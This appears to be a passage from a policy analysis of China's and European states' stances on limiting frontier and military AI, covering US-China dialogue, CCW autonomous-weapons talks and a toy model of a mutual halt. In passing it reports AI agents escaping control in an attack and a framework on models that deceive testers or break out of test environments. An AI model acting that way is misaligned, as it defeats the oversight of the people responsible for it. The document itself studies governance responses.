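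### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

China first responded with hostility to the American executives who called for slower AI development. Guo's remark of 14 September 2026 about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" sounds like a rejection of the slowdown itself, though the reports allow another interpretation.

The state news agency's report that afternoon, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), presented the remark as a reply to company heads who had called for slowing AI down. Xinhua's second version that evening, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), added that Amodei had described a Chinese advantage in AI as a risk to American national security. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the remark as an answer to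 Amodei's wish that the United States hold back China's AI capabilities.

Amodei had made both arguments in one essay, so Guo did not have to choose between them. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the second argument better, because an offer to slow down is hard to describe as vicious competition. "Fear-mongering" could apply to either. Guo did not directly say whether China thought development should be slower.

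The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He said action was needed partly because AI was developing at incredible speed, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, ETV Bharat reported.

The second statement carries more weight, because the ministry posted it on its website and it covers policy rather than tone. Guo accepted the executives' premise that AI is moving fast and could escape control, but unlike them he concluded that governments should speed up their safeguards, and he did not propose slowing development. Party writers gave the same answer after the Hugging Face attack. For negotiators, this means China will probably discuss how to make fast-moving AI safer with anyone who asks, but nobody in its government has yet agreed that development should slow down.

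Six days later, China was not among the countries that endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and it does not appear to have explained why. The call's contents offer no obvious reason, since China had supported UN talks on a new institution in 2023. The call was also not purely Western, since Singapore endorsed it.

Who wrote the text may have mattered more. Beijing wants "an equal seat" when countries set AI standards, according to Lim, and two European governments had written this text before inviting others to sign. The date was also awkward, because Xi was due in Washington two days after the launch, and Trump attacked such plans at the UN on the day in between. Chinese officials may not have wanted to begin a state visit by joining an initiative their host had just rejected. It is also possible that nobody asked them in time.

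### The channel to Washington

China's only new commitments on frontier AI in 2026 have been to the United States. American and Chinese officials had met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden, without reaching an agreement. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, according to *AI for good* (People's Daily Online, 2026). They also discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

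China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman announced the session on 24 September and placed it under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

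This arrangement has the advantage that Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and meet often. Its serious weakness is that they spend most of their time on tariffs and chips, and if those talks collapse, the AI dialogue may too. Days before the November summit, the United States restricted Chinese access to rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce has a deadline in January.

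Xi repeated his position on control during his state visit, urging Trump at the White House on 24 September to keep AI "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Over the next two days, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

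The White House published the same two points in a fact sheet and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's preference for the UN suggests that it wants almost exactly that.

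The two sides also seem to have different incidents in mind. In the talks before the summit, the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. People close to the Chinese negotiators talked about models that escape or get out of control, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian. This social media account belongs to China's state broadcaster and often carries hints about trade talks.

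The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but under the Chinese description the American government would have had to report the agents' escape as soon as it knew. Under the American description, it could have decided that an attack on one company threatened nobody's national security and not reported it. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and did as little damage, the same question would arise about whether the Chinese government had to report it, and the laboratory might not even have to tell that government.

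Yuyuan Tantian reported that time had been short in September and that the sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. It described three possible subjects:

1. Common categories and levels of risk. The two governments would first settle what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents. They would decide what to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
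3. Wider participation, so that China has a full part in discussions of AI and other countries have a say.

The second subject goes beyond a hotline, because a government that accepted a deadline and a penalty for failing to report would have a real but mild obligation. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could experiment first while Washington moved slowly. California regulates some of the largest AI companies, so it could require them to report incidents, but it cannot make a treaty with China.

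Bessent gave the American view on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes contacts between the countries. He said a direct channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

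### "Joint guardrails"

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the published accounts of what they agreed on AI do not match.

| Who | When | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, for the Chinese government | 19 November | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
| Trump, to NBC | After the meeting | Both thought that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis |
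| Trump, at the White House | 20 November | He and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us" |
| Bessent, to CNBC | 20 November | Both agreed that people must be involved in major military operations that use AI |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, presents the sentence on AI as a remark by Xi rather than a joint decision. AI comes after drugs, migration and online fraud, and the word "guardrails" does not appear. The only new decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could include AI.

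When NBC asked Trump what he meant by a minimal basis, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. The next day's announcement sounded like a change of policy, because Trump had resisted regulation, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

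The announcement also came a day after Trump attacked "globalist regulation" at APEC. The two positions are compatible if he accepts only bilateral rules. It would be hard to build a wider treaty on that basis, because China says that no small group should decide for the rest, although in practice it has been willing to negotiate bilaterally.

The Chinese account is the safer guide to what China has accepted. Xinhua had good reason to report a joint commitment if Xi had given one, since it would have shown the United States treating China as an equal. The evidence supports at most a shared wish to keep talking, plus the spoken understanding on military decisions that Bessent described.

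### Did the November dialogue take place?

Chinese officials were reluctant to give a date for the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that preparations were under way in the trade mechanism. On 24 November a caption to an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the business magazine Caixin still described the session as planned for that month.

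It is unclear whether the two sides met on that day. Neither government is known to have published an account of a meeting by early December. They may have met privately or moved the session closer to the G20 summit in Miami, where their presidents expected to see each other again. But if the officials had agreed on the definition of an incident, both sides would have had good reason to announce it.

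Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's school in Shenzhen, wanted the next round to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This would turn the exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised into a discussion of developers' duties. China already requires tests before launch, so it could agree to the principle quickly, but it would have to change what companies test for.

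China has begun to use the same format with other countries. In late November it agreed with Australia to set up a bilateral dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, United Daily News reported. China could offer the EU the same through their existing digital dialogue, without waiting for the United States.

### Risk levels in place of red lines

The Chinese proposal closest to a limit on AI development comes from a scholar, not the government. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the intelligence services, has proposed that countries agree on shared levels of risk instead of fixed red lines. The levels would help countries decide, among other things, when to slow or stop training.

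Suppose that Chinese and American testers put each new model through the same 100 simulated break-ins, and that a treaty bans any model that succeeds in more than 50. The treaty would allow a model with 49 successes and ban one with 51, though the two might be equally dangerous, because chance alone shifts the result by about five in either direction for a model that succeeds half the time. Developers would also have no reason to act until they reached the limit, when they would already have spent most of the money.

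With levels, the duties would increase with the danger. At 20 successes, a government might have to inform the other government. At 40, the two governments might consult while the developer slowed its training, and at 60, training would stop until both were satisfied with the safeguards. A small measurement error would matter less, because a developer that scored just below one level would still have the duties of the level below. The governments would also have practised talking to each other before the most serious case arose.

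Liu's approach still leaves the parties with the hardest decision, though. If training must stop at the top level, the boundary of that level is effectively a red line, and they have to agree where to put it. Having several levels also gives them more to dispute. A government whose leading company was approaching a boundary could contest the test, the score or the definition at each step while training continued.

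The idea fits the graded risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. Yuyuan Tantian also listed common risk levels first among the subjects it expected for November. So the first half of Liu's proposal, the shared scale, seems to have support among people close to the negotiations.

The second half of Liu's proposal, slowing or stopping training, appears in neither Yuyuan Tantian's list nor the government's published plans. Fu Xiaoqiang, president of CICIR, where Liu works, did not ask for slower development in his November article. China would also need a new law to carry out the proposal, because its current rules hardly apply to training.

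## What does the record on military AI show?

States began discussing limits on autonomous weapons ten years before limits on frontier models. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says the subject came up in 2013, when a UN human rights expert warned that machines might choose whom to kill. The talks on these weapons are the longest test so far of how China and the EU's member states behave when a limit on AI could become law.

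### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. Its parties can add protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. There are five protocols, the last adopted in 2003. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Since 2024 a group of government experts under a Dutch chair has worked on a draft on autonomous weapons, called the "rolling text". Most of its supporters favour a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. ThePrint reported that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for weapons that find and attack targets alone. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research's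 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened it.

The parties then had to decide at their Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four countries outside Europe proposed negotiating a protocol for 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, gave the negotiators until 2028.

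Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the consensus rule gradually weakened Schialer's proposal. A clear majority backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. At about two on Saturday morning they had a text about negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not be binding. Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by half past three.

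The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), but any party can block that too.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames the US as much as Russia. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the US delegates looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The compromise the US wanted was still slow, allowing five years for the work.

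The Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Russia was certain to object, so China did not have to block the protocol itself and could take this position without consequence. It is not known what China would have done if Russia had given way.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one despite Russia's opposition. If a majority of the parties to the CCW, at least 65, agree to a written proposal, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 70 or so states that accept the rolling text might be enough for that majority. Governments can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. But China, Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

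### What China would ban

In April 2018 China told the CCW's expert group that it wanted a short protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It soon clarified that it wanted to ban their use, not their development. Under such a ban, a state could still design, test and stockpile these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, bans development and stockpiling as well as use.

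Chinese officials have since come a little closer to addressing development. According to the South China Morning Post, Li Song, then China's arms control ambassador, said in December 2021 that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons, but he did not propose a rule.

China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The rolling text takes a similar two-tier approach, but China's ban would cover very little, because a weapon is unacceptable only if it is all of the following: lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by itself.

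An army might send a small drone over a town, programmed to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The drone would use its camera to find people and identify who is armed, then attack without human approval. If it mistook a stick or an umbrella for a rifle in one attack out of ten, it would kill about 20 unarmed people in 200 attacks.

| China's condition | The drone | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
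| Lethal | It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| Fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene | It chooses its targets, but an operator can overrule it by radio | No |
| Impossible to stop once it has started | The operator can call it back | No |
| Indiscriminate | It tries to tell armed people from others, and often fails | Probably not |
| Learns by itself and goes beyond what people expected | The army fixed its software before the launch | No |

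If the army removed the radio, the drone would also meet the second and third conditions, but a ban based on China's definition would still not cover it unless it attacked indiscriminately and taught itself new abilities in the field. A weapon that did both would endanger the soldiers who launched it, so hardly any army would want one. The condition on indiscriminate effects adds little in any case, because international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

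China does want rules requiring "appropriate" human involvement in the other weapons, including this drone. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, argues that this is closer to supervising a machine than to approving each target. One soldier watching 50 drones on a screen might be enough. China also reveals little about how it reviews the legality of its new weapons, so other states would have to take its word that they are legal.

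In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and China wants agreement on definitions and scope beforehand. China's own narrow definition is one of the main things that other states dispute, so China can support a treaty for years without having to sign one. The narrow definition could still be defended as a first step on which rivals might agree.

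China's 2018 paper on what makes a weapon autonomous included a condition about evolution, describing a device that learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. Chinese diplomats took this idea seriously enough to write it down six years before the AI Safety Governance Framework warned of AI that escapes control. But because evolution was one of five conditions, including it made their proposed ban narrower.

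### The European range

The EU's member states have no common position on a treaty. Austria has campaigned for one the longest. It introduced the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject and hosted an international conference in Vienna in April 2024. Belgium and Ireland joined Austria in proposing negotiations for 2027.

France and Germany have been more cautious. In 2017 they proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. By 2022 they, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden were supporting a two-tier approach, in which states would rule out weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The word "completely" makes this ban narrow too. It would probably not cover the drone over the town, because a commander sent it there. France and Germany differ from China mainly in wanting more detailed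 rules for the weapons that remain legal, such as limits on where and for how long an army may use them.

Accounts differ on what they wanted in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian listed both among the states that resisted a binding law. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. Both accounts may be right, since a government that proposes a mixture can keep the provisions that would restrict its own army non-binding.

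Some states on the EU's eastern flank are even warier, most likely because of Russia. A small army facing a much larger one may see cheap autonomous drones as a defence it can't do without. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also left the treaty against landmines because of the Russian threat. Finland left it too but has not opposed the resolutions on autonomous weapons, so living next to Russia alone does not explain a state's position.

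The European Parliament has gone furthest of the EU's institutions, voting in 2018 for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It also helped to put part of that demand into law. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund bars the EU from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people. This limits development only slightly, because each member state can still fund such weapons itself.

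The EU can do little else in this field. The AI Act leaves out military systems, and the EU is only an observer in Geneva. On the first day of the Review Conference, Russia objected to letting observers speak, so the delegates had to continue in an informal format.

### How they voted

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the results in its First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament before the full Assembly does.

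| Year | What the Assembly would ask for | For | Against | Abstained | China | EU states that did not vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | None abstained or voted against |
| 2024 | More talks, including some in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in the final vote |
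| 2025 | Completion of the experts' draft | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | None voted against |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Did not vote against | None voted against |

The figures for 2023 are in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) names the five EU states that abstained when the full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The 2023 resolution had called for much less. The 2024 resolution also created talks outside the CCW, so the five may have objected to the new forum as well as to the prospect of a treaty.

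*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five states that voted against the resolution on 29 October 2026 (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) but not the nine that abstained. China may have abstained for a fourth time. A Chinese vote in favour would have been a real change, because this was the first of the four resolutions to call for negotiations.

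China abstained on the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and did not vote against the 2026 resolution. The United States, by contrast, voted for the first two and against the last two.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits in 2023 to agree on principles for all military uses of AI, including intelligence and planning. None of the resulting texts is binding, and the great powers have lost interest in them.

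At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 states endorsed a general call for responsible use, including China, the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". Fortune (2024) reported that the United States and many European governments supported it but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, including France, Germany and the Netherlands but not China or the United States.

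In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese analyst named Jin explains the two countries' decision. He says that verification is extremely difficult because military AI involves closely guarded secrets, and that each side fears the other would cheat. He adds that the declaration was too general to address concrete risks, so there was little point in signing it. This last argument is weak in China's case, because China endorsed the even more general 2023 text and became less enthusiastic as the texts became more specific.

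### Nuclear weapons, and the November 2026 understanding

The Seoul blueprint, which China did not endorse, said that people must keep control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation.

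In a bilateral meeting with Biden, China thus accepted a narrower version of a commitment it had declined to sign in Seoul. The Seoul blueprint covered every action connected with using nuclear weapons, which could include the computer analysis of a radar warning, while the Lima statement covered only the final decision. The change of partner probably mattered more than the change of wording, because Xi spoke to Biden as the leader of one of two equal powers, whereas in Seoul China would have been one signatory among 60. The promise also required neither side to give up much, because no government is known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

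The understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November 2026 would go further, because it also covers conventional war. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are two different rules. If a general approved an attack and 300 drones then chose their own targets, the general's approval would satisfy the second rule, but the first would require a person to be involved in each of the 300 choices.

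The Chinese account of the meeting does not show which rule Xi accepted, if either. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the account's sentence on human control, which does not mention armed forces.

Xi and Trump met on the Thursday of the Review Conference, so the delegates in Geneva could have used any agreement immediately. According to Bot Mutiny, the Americans told the delegates that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. But the United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, and early on Saturday the delegates deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. If the presidents agreed on a rule, it had no visible effect in Geneva, the only place where states were negotiating about it.

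Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that week, promising talks on reducing nuclear risks but giving no timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. The article's account of the declaration does not mention AI. Still, such talks would be an obvious place to make the Lima sentence more precise, and they would include Russia, which was not part of the Lima statement.

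### Does the record carry over to frontier models?

The difficulty of verifying limits on military AI applies only partly to limits on AI development. An inspector who takes a drone apart cannot tell whether a soldier must approve each attack, because the army can change that with a software update after the inspector leaves. A large data centre is harder to hide, so Jin's objection is weaker against a cap on training compute than against rules for weapons. It remains strong against limits on how a company uses a finished model internally, such as to develop a successor.

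Frontier models also pose a different risk to governments than autonomous weapons do. An autonomous weapon that works gives its owner an advantage, and most of the danger falls on the enemy and on civilians. A frontier model that escapes human control could do its first damage in the country that built it. China has said for years that it wants to keep AI under control, and because its own safety is at stake with frontier models, it may accept stricter limits on them than it has accepted on weapons in Geneva. This holds only as long as Beijing sees frontier models mainly as civilian technology. If its generals come to depend on the most capable models, they will resist a cap for the same reasons they resist a broad weapons ban.

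A limit on frontier AI development would also need fewer states. Dozens of countries can build or buy autonomous drones, while companies in two countries build most frontier models. The United States and China could start with a bilateral agreement, which neither Russia nor the other parties to the CCW could veto. After the Lima meeting, bilateral talks look like the more promising format for China.

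China is likely to approach definitions in talks on AI development as it has in talks on military AI. It could offer to ban AI only if it is more capable than people, impossible to shut down, able to improve itself and hostile, all at once. A company could then legally build a self-improving system by adding an off switch. The red lines drawn by scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 avoid this problem because each applies on its own. A system that copies itself without human approval crosses a line even if it does nothing else wrong. Negotiators who receive a Chinese list of conditions should first find out whether a system has to meet all of them or only one.

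The record suggests that EU members would divide differently over military AI than over commercial models. In the 2023 dispute about the AI Act, the governments with companies to protect resisted binding rules. On weapons, some of the strongest doubts about limits come from states that have no frontier developer but fear a Russian attack. A treaty that covered government and military models would need the consent of both groups. A treaty on commercial models could avoid affecting the eastern states' defences.

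China was willing in 2018 to ban the use of a weapon but not its development. This is the most discouraging part of the record, because compute caps, pauses and a ban on superintelligence all limit development. China has accepted a limit on development before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty provides for inspections, and the United States also joined it.

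## Would a limit serve China's interests, and would China keep it?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* reported that some Chinese officials likened the model to a nuclear weapon of the AI era. The article added that Beijing knows Washington can keep foreigners away from the best American models, and so is backing Chinese developers with a national fund and easier stock market listings. The nuclear powers eventually agreed on limits, but most of them wanted their own nuclear weapons first.

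### Why China might join

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a Guardian report. Version 3.0 of China's voluntary safety framework covers the risk of models improving themselves, deceiving their testers or breaking out of test environments, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express.

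Because China and the United States are rivals, either could also mistake an AI accident for an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), who works on security at Tsinghua University, describes an AI system that malfunctions and strikes the other country's computers. The government under attack might have little time to tell an accident from an act of war. Xiao wants the two governments to have emergency contacts for such cases. A limit that made these accidents rarer would protect China from American mistakes as well as its own.

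A country that is behind may gain from a halt because the country ahead has to stop too. The Carnegie Endowment cites estimates that American firms would produce at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American computing power at 9 to 12 times China's. If AI systems take over most AI research, the country with more chips can run more of these systems and may pull further ahead every month. A Chinese leader who expected this would have good reason to accept a halt at home in exchange for one in America. Chinese officials are unlikely to say so in public, since that would mean admitting that China was losing.

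China could probably enforce a limit on its own companies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that the state's control over infrastructure and business would let it step in after a serious AI incident. The state has been harsh with successful companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But China's AI rules do not require laboratories to report training runs, so officials may not know about a run they would want to stop.

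### Why China might refuse

Su does not expect China to slow down on terms set by American companies. He says Beijing regards AI as core to national sovereignty and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua says no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. The newspaper belongs to the Party and chose its experts accordingly, but independent analysts have reached similar conclusions. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece, notes that China is adding power stations much faster than the United States. A halt now would come just as cheap electricity began to help Chinese data centres.

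AI is also part of China's plans for growth and defence. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It also wants AI to strengthen the armed forces. During a halt, factories and hospitals could keep using their existing models. Generals would be harder to reassure, because they have to plan for a rival that breaks the agreement.

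American export controls make all of this worse, and Amodei called for tighter ones in his essay. The weekend it appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in a journal of the internet regulator. He accused "some countries" of using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. He was very unlikely to be replying to an essay that had just come out, so this suspicion predates Amodei's proposal.

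Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have quietly become tools of industrial policy that shield some firms and make export controls look respectable. Dong considers the dangers real but objects to Americans writing the tests for American products. China could withdraw that objection if Chinese scientists helped to write the tests.

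### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China's willingness to stop depends partly on what it is trying to build. In 2025 RAND described the Chinese government as interested mainly in practical uses of AI, while Washington talked of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Some prominent Chinese figures still describe China's priorities as practical, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says the country is focused on solving practical problems of development.

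Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, partly disagrees in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. China's five-year plan of March 2026 tells the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI and lists this separately from ordinary large models. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing curious about AGI rather than convinced. She finds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer than automating software research. This theory is attractive in China, which is short of chips, because it favours a country with many factories.

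Laboratory leaders spoke more directly about self-improvement as 2026 went on:

- In January Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted that "AI training AI" would become a reality. He also asked for more education in AI safety, according to Caixin Global (2026).
- In September Z.ai, the company also known as Zhipu, said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a 5-billion-dollar fundraising round on its next models and its "fully self-training system". Four days later researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a five-stage route to recursive self-improvement, without a timetable. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* covered both.
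- In November Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and said that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*.

These remarks concern AGI and automated research, and none announces a state project to build superintelligence. Most likely, the government mainly wants to spread AI applications while several leading Chinese companies work on self-improving AI. This is fairly good news for a treaty, because Beijing could give up something it has not yet made a national goal, though it may soon become one.

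Qian also warns foreigners against waiting for Chinese companies to use American terms such as "recursive self-improvement". MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but it did not use that term. A treaty would therefore have to define the activity it covers, such as letting AI systems design and run training experiments without human approval.

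### An invented example

A simple model shows how fear of disaster, the wish to catch up and the temptation to cheat interact. Its numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for China, the trailing state.

- If both countries halt frontier development, China gets 3.
- If both race, China gets 4, minus the expected loss from a disaster.
- If China races in secret while the United States halts, China gets 10, minus the same expected loss.

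A disaster is a loss of 100 and has the same probability, *p*, whenever anyone races. The expected loss is therefore 100*p*, or 4 if *p* is 4%.

China prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race if 3 > 4 − 100*p*, that is, if the probability *p* is above 1%. But without inspection, China could sign and then race in secret, so it would keep its word only if 3 > 10 − 100*p*, that is, if *p* is above 7%.

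| Probability of disaster | Both halt | Both race | China races in secret | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 | Race rather than accept a halt it would have to keep |
| 4% | 3 | 0 | 6 | Accept a halt, and cheat if nobody is checking |
| 8% | 3 | −4 | 2 | Accept a halt and keep it |

If the probability is between 1% and 7%, whether a halt lasts depends on verification. Inspections can be imperfect and still deter cheating. If the United States starts racing again as soon as it catches China cheating, China ends up with the value of a mutual race. At a probability of 4%, China then gets 6 if it cheats undetected, 0 if it is caught and 3 if it complies, so China loses by cheating if the inspectors have a better than even chance of catching it. At 2%, they would need a chance better than five in six.

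Suppose the United States offers access to chips worth 1 in return for the halt. The halt is then worth 4 to China, which prefers it to a mutual race at any probability above zero. But the chips do not remove the temptation to cheat. If China takes them and races in secret, it gets 11 minus the expected loss, so it still keeps an uninspected halt only if the probability is above 7%. In practice the problem would be worse, because chips bought for hospitals can also train a frontier model.

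The model has no numbers for the United States, which might refuse a halt because it expects to win. It also ignores the outcome in which the United States cheats and China does not. Beijing would fear that outcome most, and would want inspectors in American data centres too. The model uses the same probability for two countries racing in the open as for one working slowly in secret, though the open race may be more dangerous. It also leaves out the possibility that a company cheats without its government knowing.

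Nobody can measure the probability of losing control of AI. A Chinese leader who believed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of a complete loss of control, and thought it would mean a disaster on this scale, would comply with a halt even without inspectors. But a leader who agreed with Yann LeCun that the fear is misplaced would not sign one.

### What could chips buy?

The United States has so far kept export controls out of its AI talks with China. Bessent's 20 September proposal for an incident alert system did not address these controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Earlier that month, Xiao had asked both sides not to impose new sanctions just before a round of talks. In November, Washington nevertheless tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen summit and signed a declaration with nine partners on keeping AI supply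 chains from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The declaration does not name China.

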